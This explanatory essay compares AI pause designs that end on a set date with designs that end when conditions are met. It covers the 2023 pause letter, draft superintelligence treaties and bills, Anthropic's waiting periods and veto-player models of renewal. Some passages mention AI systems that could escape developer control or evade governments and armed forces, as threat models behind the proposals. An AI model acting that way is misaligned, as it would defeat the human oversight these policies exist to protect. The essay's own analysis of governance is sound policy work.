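# Should an AI pause end on a set date or when conditions are met?

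## What is the difference between a pause with an end date and a halt until conditions are met?

An AI pause is a proposed halt to training AI models stronger than those that already exist. Training means building a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. Most proposals would halt only the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and would not affect other AI research or existing products. Supporters argue that companies are building these systems faster than anyone is learning to control or govern them. Opponents argue that a pause would delay large benefits and give an advantage to rivals who ignored it.

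A fixed-duration pause ends on a stated date unless someone acts to extend it. A condition-based halt has no end date and lasts until someone judges that stated conditions are met, for instance that developers can show a stronger model will stay under human control. The choice determines whether anyone has to act to keep the halt in place. It also affects how hard the halt is to agree to, and whether it is more likely to end too early or last too long. Researchers have spent more effort on what a halt should forbid than on how it should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observed that the mechanism for weakening or ending such an agreement "has received little attention", and that some people see the lack of consensus about it as a barrier to reaching any agreement.

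### Two demands from March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter, dated 22 March, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for "at least 6 months". More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and the list later passed 31,000.

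The request was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. Two days after the letter became news, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that general AI research could continue, that existing products could stay on the market, and that very few companies were able to train anything larger than GPT-4 in any case. Critics had asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold.

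The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that followed them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers build new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and settle who is liable when AI causes harm. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium". The signatories did not say how long this moratorium would last or what would end it.

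Read strictly, the most famous proposal for a time-limited AI pause has no end date. The letter's signatories asked for "at least" six months, which sets a minimum but no maximum. A lab that stopped for six months would have done what they asked, but the letter doesn't require it to restart then or name anyone who could tell it to wait longer. The signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. That is close to a condition for resuming, but the letter includes no test for it and doesn't name anyone to judge whether it has been met.

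The proposed pause was soon described as lasting six months rather than at least six. The headline on Kahn's *Fortune* article called it a "6-month ban", and the Future of Life Institute's own FAQs described a pause "for 6 months". In those FAQs, the institute's staff admitted that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They also answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months is too short for that, which is reassuring only if the pause ends at six months. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom the institute had consulted on the draft, told reporters at the launch that "six months is not going to be enough" but "we have to start somewhere", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded.

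Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that six months would be better than nothing, but that the signatories were asking for too little. The moratorium on large new training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", he argued, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), track every GPU sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap over the years. A long halt needs a falling cap because training methods grow more efficient, so a fixed limit that works for six months would allow steadily stronger models over a decade.

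Yudkowsky opposed a set end date because of how much work he thought had to be done during the halt. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also expected no second chance, because if the first such system were unsafe, it would kill everyone before anyone could correct the mistake and halt again. He said he would back a six-month moratorium if there were a plan for survival that needed only six months, but that no such plan existed. On this view, the two sides disagreed about duration mostly because they had different tasks in mind. Six months might be enough to draft and audit a set of protocols, but Yudkowsky wanted time to solve a scientific problem that nobody knew how to solve.

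He did not set a condition for ending the halt. He listed what was missing (precision, preparation, new scientific insights) but did not say which finding would let training restart, or who would make it. His demand is therefore open-ended but not fully condition-based. The two kinds of halt are easy to confuse because neither has an end date. A halt with no written condition for ending it lasts until people with the power to change it decide to, for whatever reasons they have at the time. David Manheim, arguing for a moratorium in *What's in a Pause* in September 2023, distinguished "indefinite" from "permanent". Under his proposal, rules would relax as safety experts came to agree that particular kinds of system were safe.

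### What had happened by September 2023

The six months ended on 22 September 2023, and no major lab had paused. Hurst (2023) wrote in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that "it's fair to say the major players did not press the pause button", and pointed to Meta's release of Llama 2 and Anthropic's release of Claude 2. In *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023), Gizmodo described the so-called pause as "more like a firing gun". Fortune (2023) reported in July that Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had launched his own AI company, xAI. That September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

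No halt began, so the letter did not test a fixed-duration pause. Nobody learned whether labs would have restarted on schedule or whether anyone would have pressed for an extension. Many of the people behind the letter had not expected it to bring about a pause. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree", as reported by Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said much the same to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, explaining that he had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down. Very few of the signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) had signed because they thought a pause might follow. The episode shows how little a voluntary request could do against competing companies in 2023, but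 it provides almost no evidence about end dates.

Governments acted, but none moved towards a halt. The White House had gathered technology executives and obtained voluntary safety commitments. Senators had held hearings, one of which cited the letter. The European Parliament had sent the institute a formal reply and, as Hurst reported, had voted for the AI Act by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, although the final text was still under negotiation. Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI for 1 and 2 November. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said the letter's organisers had failed to get a pause but could be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, took a harsher view of the results, saying "No new laws have passed." Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the signatories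 had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). "Expires" is an odd word for a request that had set only a minimum, and it suggests that the institute had by then accepted the popular reading of six months as a fixed term. More tellingly, the institute recommended regulation rather than another six-month pause. It asked governments to register large accumulations of computing power, audit powerful systems, and require licences to deploy them, which developers would get only by proving the systems safe, secure and ethical.

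A licence of that kind is an exit condition applied to one model at a time, with no set date. Tegmark compared the idea to the way the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines, works, telling Albergotti that a company that takes longer to show its product is safe waits longer. Albergotti objected that by the time there is a system to test, someone has already created it. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses, well before there is anything to sell. Albergotti's objection is also a fair one to raise about the institute's recommendations, because the letter had covered training and the proposed licences covered deployment. A condition that a developer must meet before release does nothing about risks that arise while the model is still in the lab.

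### The four features that define a halt

Neither the institute nor Yudkowsky had written anything legally enforceable. Four questions help compare designs: what ends each one, what happens if nobody acts, who decides, and how it can be extended.

One sentence of ordinary legislation can settle all four questions. British MPs once debated a clause, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 1* (2000), under which an Act on regulation would expire five years after it passed unless a named minister made an order during the fifth year to continue it. The time limit would be five years, the law would lapse if nobody acted, the minister would decide whether to extend it, and an extension would take a ministerial order but no new Act.

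| | The 2023 letter | Yudkowsky's demand | The British clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends it? | Not stated; six months is a minimum | Not stated | The fifth anniversary |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Unclear; each lab would choose for itself | The halt continues | The law expires |
| Who decides? | The labs, or governments under the fallback | Governments, by international agreement | One minister |
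| How can it be extended? | No procedure | No extension needed | By order in the fifth year |

A pause with an end date has a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or agreement on a set date unless someone renews it. An example would be a ban on training runs above a certain size "until 31 December 2028". Legislators use such clauses when they feel that Parliament "should have the chance to decide on its merits again", according to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*. A halt until conditions are met has an exit condition, a stated fact or finding that allows the halt to be relaxed or lifted, such as a certificate from independent evaluators that a model cannot escape its developers' control. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, has two: broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Anyone can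 check whether a date has arrived, but someone has to judge whether a condition has been met, and much of the argument over condition-based halts is about who that should be.

A conditional halt can end in stages. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Under a cap on training computation, the cap would rise a step each time developers satisfied a relaxation condition, and a high enough cap would no longer restrain anyone.

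A drafter who fears that a condition will never be met can add a backstop date, the latest date on which the measure ends or takes effect even if the condition is unmet. For example, a pause could last "until the evaluators certify the model, and in any case no later than 1 January 2030." A backstop can also start a halt. In *What's in a Pause*, Manheim urged countries to immediately pass laws that would ban, from 2025, any model larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. The ban would have begun then even if diplomats had failed to create the body.

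A pause with an end date and a halt until conditions are met differ in what happens if nobody acts. If a legislature is deadlocked over whether to continue a ban, a ban with a sunset clause lapses on its end date, while an open-ended ban stays in force.

How often the default decides whether a pause continues depends on how many people or institutions must agree to a change. The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), called them veto players. He argued that policy change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move further apart. In the United States, the veto players for an ordinary law are the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, though two-thirds of both chambers can overrule the president. The House alone could therefore let a pause with an end date expire by declining to extend it,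 or keep an open-ended pause in place by declining to repeal it.

Treaties can give far more parties a veto. Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. If a worldwide moratorium included no other way out, any signatory could block a joint decision to end it. States rarely accept such a strict commitment, and many treaties let one party withdraw, usually after a notice period, while the others remain bound. Some, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also require the departing state to say which extraordinary events led it to leave.

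Extension is the last of the four, and it can reverse the effect of an end date. Finke describes a time limit that ends with a conference where the signatories vote on whether to continue. If the vote fails or never takes place, the limits lapse. Under automatic renewal, by contrast, a measure continues for another term unless a party objects, so a two-year halt runs for two more years if no signatory writes to stop it. Such a halt has an end date, but in a deadlock it continues as if it had none, provided nobody objects.

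Most real measures mix these features, so a proposal's label is a poor guide to how it would work. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018), which discusses British counter-terrorism law, describes several forms of sunset clause, from a bare expiry date to an automatic review of the law. Finke's recommendation for an AI treaty combines a fixed period, conditions and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A new organisation, set up at the start of the fixed period, would specify the conditions that apply after it. The date would therefore end only the first phase, and states would agree to wait on conditions that had not yet been written.

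## What do current AI proposals say about how a halt would end?

Few people who have drafted AI halts since 2025 have used end dates. Most proposals for new laws and treaties would stop the most dangerous kinds of AI development permanently or until some condition is met. Finke's treaty design is an exception, as it opens with a fixed five-year phase. Fixed periods come mainly from the AI company Anthropic, whose periods last between two weeks and three months.

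The public proposals mostly target superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a short appeal with tens of thousands of signatures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty showing how a ban on superintelligence could work, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to the UK Parliament. That month two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other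 advanced AI.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for short compulsory delays and announced some voluntary ones in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested limits on how capable models may become, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

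| Proposal | What stops? | What ends the halt? | What happens if nobody acts? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The ban continues | Not stated |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | A solution to the problem of controlling superintelligence | The halt continues | A council, at first the US and China |
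| Sanders and Casar: ban | Superintelligence | Only repeal | The ban continues | Congress and the president |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Work on models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A working federal AI department with rules | The pause continues | The new department |
| UK bill, drafted by ControlAI | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Only repeal | The ban continues | Parliament |
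| Waiting period proposed by Amodei | Use of a much stronger new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days | The wait ends | A government agency, which could lengthen it |
| Anthropic's trial | The same use, inside Anthropic | 14 days | The wait ends | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | One large training run | At least six weeks | Anthropic starts when it chooses | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's limits | Models above an agreed level of capability | Proof of adequate safeguards | The limit stays | The labs, by agreement |

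### Halts by law or treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with both broad scientific consensus that the technology is safe and strong public support. If scientists agreed that it was safe but most of the public still opposed it, the ban would continue. The statement does not say how to measure either condition, or who would announce that both had been met. For example, it does not specify whether agreement among 70 per cent of AI researchers would count as broad consensus, or whether public support would mean an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. Anyone who turned the statement into law would have to settle these points, and each choice could move the end of the ban by years.

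The statement is also narrower than the 2023 letter, which covered anything more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could comply with the statement and still train stronger models every few months, as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would stop developers much earlier, because nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a dangerous system. Their treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Several models that existed in 2025 exceed the upper limit. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which Yudkowsky wanted to address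 with a falling cap.

This halt would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, and the researchers think solving it could take decades, so Article XV of their draft gives the treaty unlimited duration, with a 12-month process for states to withdraw. But solving alignment is more a goal than a test for when to end the halt. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether scientists had solved it, especially if one was losing more money from the halt than the other.

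An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The drafters kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, including the limits on training. In Tsebelis's terms, they cut the number of veto players from every signatory to a handful. With only two members, however, the council probably could not relax the limits if either objected. Either could also leave, which would probably end the halt for everyone. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

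*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, proposed measures strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The 20 years describe how long the measures should hold, not when they would lapse. A drafter could use such a target to decide how strict the rules must be without writing a date into them.

In a September press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the American bill's sponsors said they would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" the development of advanced AI. The ban has no exit condition. Building superintelligence would remain a crime until Congress repealed the law, even if every AI researcher came to believe it was safe, and some offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. The 2025 statement would eventually allow superintelligence, so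 the bill goes further on this point.

The temporary pause would begin at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it would apply to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready, but descriptions of "ready" vary. Sanders and Casar wrote in their summary that the regulator must be "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Stan wrote that it must be fully staffed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentioned only new safety rules. A new department could easily publish rules a year or more before it was fully staffed, so a company could wait much longer to start a training run under Stan's description than under Cappelletti's.

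On any of these readings, the pause would end because the government was prepared, whether or not anyone had shown that stronger models were safe. Developers would then have to submit plans for each model to the department before development and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had similarly recommended a licence for each powerful system when its six months ran out in 2023. Sanders and Casar added a halt while the licensing body is created. The ban on superintelligence would remain after developers resumed work.

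A condition about institutions is easier to check than one about scientific consensus, but it gives politicians odd incentives. A Congress that disliked the pause could end it by quickly funding a department with permissive rules. Members who disliked new federal agencies could refuse to fund the department, which would prolong the pause, perhaps against their own wishes.

Sanders had proposed a different ending six months earlier. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on 25 March, nobody could build new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Congress can already repeal any moratorium, so this condition would add no new way to end one. It would mostly express an intention that protections should come before construction. The September bill would instead let a department end the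 pause without another vote in Congress. Cappelletti thinks that bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

The clauses that prohibit superintelligence in the UK draft have no end date or exit condition. ControlAI says the purpose is "to achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The draft defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because this definition is based on what a system could do, a developer who proved that a system would never choose to do it would still be breaking the law. Many supporters of a condition-based halt are waiting for that kind of proof.

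Ministers would have more room to adjust the rules around the ban. They would have to prescribe precautions against dangerous AI skills such as hacking, and give Parliament a written explanation of why the precautions are adequate and no more restrictive than necessary. They would review that assessment at least every six months. Unlike a sunset clause, this deadline would leave the precautions in force even if a minister reviewed them late or changed nothing.

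ControlAI wants the British law proposed in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* to be a first step towards an international agreement, which the government would have a duty to pursue. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

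### Company promises and delays

AI companies have also promised to halt under certain conditions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, if its safeguards fell behind. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted that promise back to the company. Meta and OpenAI made similar statements in 2025. Under this kind of promise, the company stops when its safeguards fall behind and resumes when they catch up, and it decides for itself when each has happened.

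Anthropic had promised to stop unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version says Anthropic would delay development if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. This also changes how a halt would end. Anthropic could previously have resumed once it had better safeguards, but now it seems that a rival catching up would be enough, even if the safeguards had not improved.

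In November, Amodei argued that a general halt is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which gave a condition for starting a halt, but he did not say what would end it. He does think that AI companies are moving too fast, and he proposed a law to slow them down.

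Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would follow a defined procedure so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Blocking a single model would be a small condition-based halt that would presumably last until the developer had reduced the risk.

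Amodei's waiting period would end after a set time. It addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies have done this in modest ways for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. Amodei fears the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor and no human takes part or understands what is happening. The rule would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". After finishing such a model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company could still test the model during the wait, and the waiting period alone would not prevent it from selling the model to customers. Each later model that was capable enough would start a new wait.

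The restriction on a model would end on schedule unless the agency in charge extended it, so an overworked agency would let every model through on time. The agency could "increase it substantially", but Amodei did not say what the agency would have to find first. A worried agency could therefore, in principle, hold a model back for a very long time. Companies would also argue about which models count as significantly better. A developer that improved its models in many small steps might claim that none of the steps triggered the rule.

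ControlAI's UK draft would make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems largely carry out with aims or methods no person has approved before each main stage. Offenders could face life in prison, while under Amodei's proposal a company could begin some of the same work after two or three months.

Anthropic has adopted two delays voluntarily. As an experiment, it will hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it in capabilities research. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the postponement and that smaller-scale research would continue. The six weeks are a minimum, like the six months in the 2023 letter, and he named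 no result that the security and alignment work must achieve before pretraining begins.

These measures also include a condition-based halt. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers can't tell from this condition how long they will wait, whereas a researcher inside the company knows when the 14 days end. Neither measure is legally binding, and Anthropic could change its mind about either.

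Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Each limit would stay in place until developers did so, however long that took. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company that failed to show convincing safeguards would be held back only if an agency noticed the failure and stepped in. People disagree about whether officials can judge such safeguards well enough to base a whole policy on them.

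OpenAI's plan also needs a way to measure capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied, in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. A waiting period largely avoids this problem because, although someone must still decide which models are strong enough to trigger it, everyone can agree on whether 60 days have passed.

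### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported most of the results for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, can automate nearly all white-collar work.

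| Measure | Main assumption | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Applied throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Begins in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's single figure for the six-week pretraining delay, 2 to 3 days, refers to the arrival of "dangerous capabilities" in general. All of these numbers are medians, and those for the 60 to 90 day wait come from very wide ranges. Lifland called the assumption for that wait generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only models that are significantly better. He also thought the forecast for the pretraining delay was slightly too low.

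Postponing a training run by six weeks would delay dangerous AI by less than three days, while a wait of only two weeks would delay it by two weeks or more. One reason the six-week postponement has so little effect is that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments with their best existing model. The run should benefit from that work when it starts in January, so the company recovers most of the lost time. Another reason is that the delay happens only once.

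A waiting period happens again with every new model, and it withholds the thing that would have accelerated the research. Suppose a new model would let a lab work twice as fast as its old one did. During a 14-day wait the lab keeps using the old model, and so completes only what the new one would have helped it do in 7 days. It has lost a week. More generally, if *w* is the length of the wait and *r* is the lab's old research speed divided by its new speed, then

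delay per model = *w* × (1 − *r*)

In the example, *r* is one half and the delay is 7 days, so after four successive models the lab would be 28 days behind. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows why the delays in the table are longer for the later milestone. It also shows that a waiting period would achieve little if new models barely help with research, because *r* would be close to 1 and the lab would lose almost no time. The rule delays a lab most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei wants to slow it down.

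If models began to arrive every few weeks, the wait would also limit how often one generation could help build the next. A 60-day wait would allow this about six times a year, and a 90-day wait about four. A single pause would not limit developers' pace after it ended.

Even the most optimistic figure in the table is under half a year, however, and Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He supports the waiting period but would make it longer. His first choice is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. In the other condition-based proposals, developers restart because something has gone well, such as a scientific advance or the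 opening of a new regulator. Lifland's plan also allows a restart when things go badly, in which case development would resume before anyone knew how to do it safely.

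## How does a default expiry shift the burden of action?

Without an end date, a halt continues until its opponents win a vote to end it. An end date shifts the burden to its supporters, who must win a vote to extend it. The first US Congress debated this in 1789 when deciding whether a tax on imports should expire. Some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress included the date, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), a study of laws that expire.

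The US Constitution also uses a default expiry, barring Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule because it would force legislators to vote regularly, in front of their constituents, on whether to keep an army. If they failed to act, the army would lose its funding. A sunset clause in an AI pause has the opposite effect, because inaction leaves companies free to train. Anyone who fears frontier AI as Hamilton's contemporaries feared a standing army would probably prefer to make developers keep asking for permission.

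### An example with three veto players

Suppose that three veto players, such as the House, the Senate and the president, each favour a halt with probability 0.7 and oppose it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A halt with an end date continues only if all three agree to renew it, which happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. An open-ended halt ends only if all three agree to repeal it, which happens with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so with the same opinions it survives with probability 0.973.

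If each player's probability of supporting the halt falls to 0.2, perhaps because researchers have made AI much easier to control, the halt with an end date lapses with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. All three players agree to repeal the open-ended halt with probability only 0.8³ = 0.512, so it stays in force almost half the time, even though each player was likely to oppose it.

If each of *n* veto players favours the halt with probability *p*, a halt with an end date survives with probability *pⁿ* and an open-ended one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The difference is the probability that the players disagree.

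| Support from each of three players | Halt with an end date survives | Open-ended halt survives | Players disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.999 | 0.270 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.973 | 0.630 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.480 |

If the three players always agree, for instance because one disciplined party controls them, both halts survive with probability 0.7 and the default makes no difference. Real governments fall somewhere between full agreement and full independence. If the players voted as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, a halt would survive with probability of about 0.52 with an end date and 0.84 without one. Extra veto players widen the gap. With ten independent players at 0.7 each, a halt with an end date has less than a 3 per cent chance of renewal, while an open-ended one is almost impossible to repeal.

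The model covers a single vote, whereas a halt that needs renewal every two years faces the same test after each election. It also assumes that the vote takes place. Legislatures have far more bills than time, and expiring programmes tend to get priority, as Adler and Wilkerson explain in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* (2013). So a bill to renew a halt would probably reach the floor, while a bill to repeal one might wait for years, even if it had the votes to pass.

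Legislators also look ahead, so the probability of 0.7 depends on the design. The policy they choose today becomes the status quo they must later keep or overturn. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) models lawmaking on this basis. A senator who thinks a halt is right for now but may be wrong in three years could reasonably vote against an open-ended halt and for a temporary one.

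Finally, laws create their own supporters. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) follows a public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, then grew in scope and size until it was extremely hard to repeal. This is evidence against the model's bleak forecast for renewals, but it may not carry over well to an AI halt. A subsidy gives money to a few recipients who will fight to keep it. A halt would benefit everyone else a little but cost a few companies a great deal, so the most motivated lobbyists would probably want it to lapse.

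### Whose vote decides

Treating the Senate as a single player hides the individual senators whose votes decide the outcome. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, argued that judging a temporary law requires understanding how uncertain its renewal is, and offered a framework for studying that uncertainty. Pivotal politics is a model of Congress that ranks legislators by how much they like a proposal. The pivotal legislator is the one whose vote completes the required majority.

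If all 100 US senators stood in such a line, with the keenest supporter of the halt first, renewal would depend on the 60th senator, because most bills need 60 votes to move forward under the filibuster rule. Repeal also needs 60 votes, so 41 supporters can stop it. The halt's survival would then depend on the 41st senator, who likes it more than the 60th does. The president can shift both positions, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

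| | Senators needed to renew an expiring halt | Senators needed to protect an open-ended halt from repeal |
|---|---|---|
| President favours the halt | 60 | 34 |
| President opposes the halt | 67 | 41 |

Whoever is president, supporters of an expiring halt need 26 more senators than supporters of an open-ended one. A halt with 50 supporters in the Senate would lapse on its end date under either president, and would survive under either if it had no end date. (The House matters too, but it normally needs only a simple majority.)

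### What it costs to keep a halt going

Gersen compares permanent and temporary laws by the political effort they require. Legislators spend effort on passing a law, and supporters then spend more on protecting it from repeal. A temporary law is usually easier to pass the first time, but its supporters have to pay again when it comes up for renewal. Suppose that passing it costs *T*, renewing it after *k* years costs *R*, and passing a permanent version would cost *E*. People care less about future costs, so let δ be the weight they give today to a cost that falls due in a year. Leaving aside the cost of protecting either law, and counting only one renewal, the temporary law is cheaper if

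*T* + δ*ᵏR* < *E*

For example, suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass, a temporary one takes 60 each time, and δ is 0.95. If the temporary law is renewed once, the total is about 111 units for a three-year term and about 96 for a ten-year term. Shorter terms therefore usually take more effort, although Gersen finds no general rule about whether temporary or permanent laws take more once the effort of protecting them is included.

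A default expiry clearly affects when each side has to act. Opponents of a three-year halt have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year, since they can wait and block the renewal with less effort. Supporters therefore face little opposition for two years and a hard fight in the third. With a ten-year halt, both sides would at first behave as if it were permanent. Supporters of an open-ended halt may face an attempt at repeal in any year, and their opponents can choose the moment, perhaps during a recession or just after a rival country has announced a breakthrough. A sunset clause sets the date years in advance, and supporters must have enough backing to renew the halt then, regardless of what else is happening.

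Gersen also thinks that repeated votes help legislators to use new information, a benefit that Kysar (2011) doubts they get in practice.

### The reverse veto at the United Nations

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Permanent members normally use the veto to stop the Council from acting, but in 1993 the legal scholar David Caron described a second use, which he called the "reverse veto". Once the Council has imposed sanctions with no end date, lifting them takes another resolution, so one permanent member can keep them in force even if the other fourteen members want to end them.

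The Council's measures against North Korea included both defaults. The sanctions began in 2006 and have no expiry date. In 2009 the Council set up a panel of eight experts to investigate violations, with a mandate that would expire unless the Council renewed it. The Council renewed it unanimously for 14 years.

In early 2024 Russia proposed that the whole sanctions regime on North Korea should also need renewal every year, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Russia could not lift the sanctions without the agreement of the United States, Britain and France, but an annual expiry would have let it end them alone by vetoing the next renewal.

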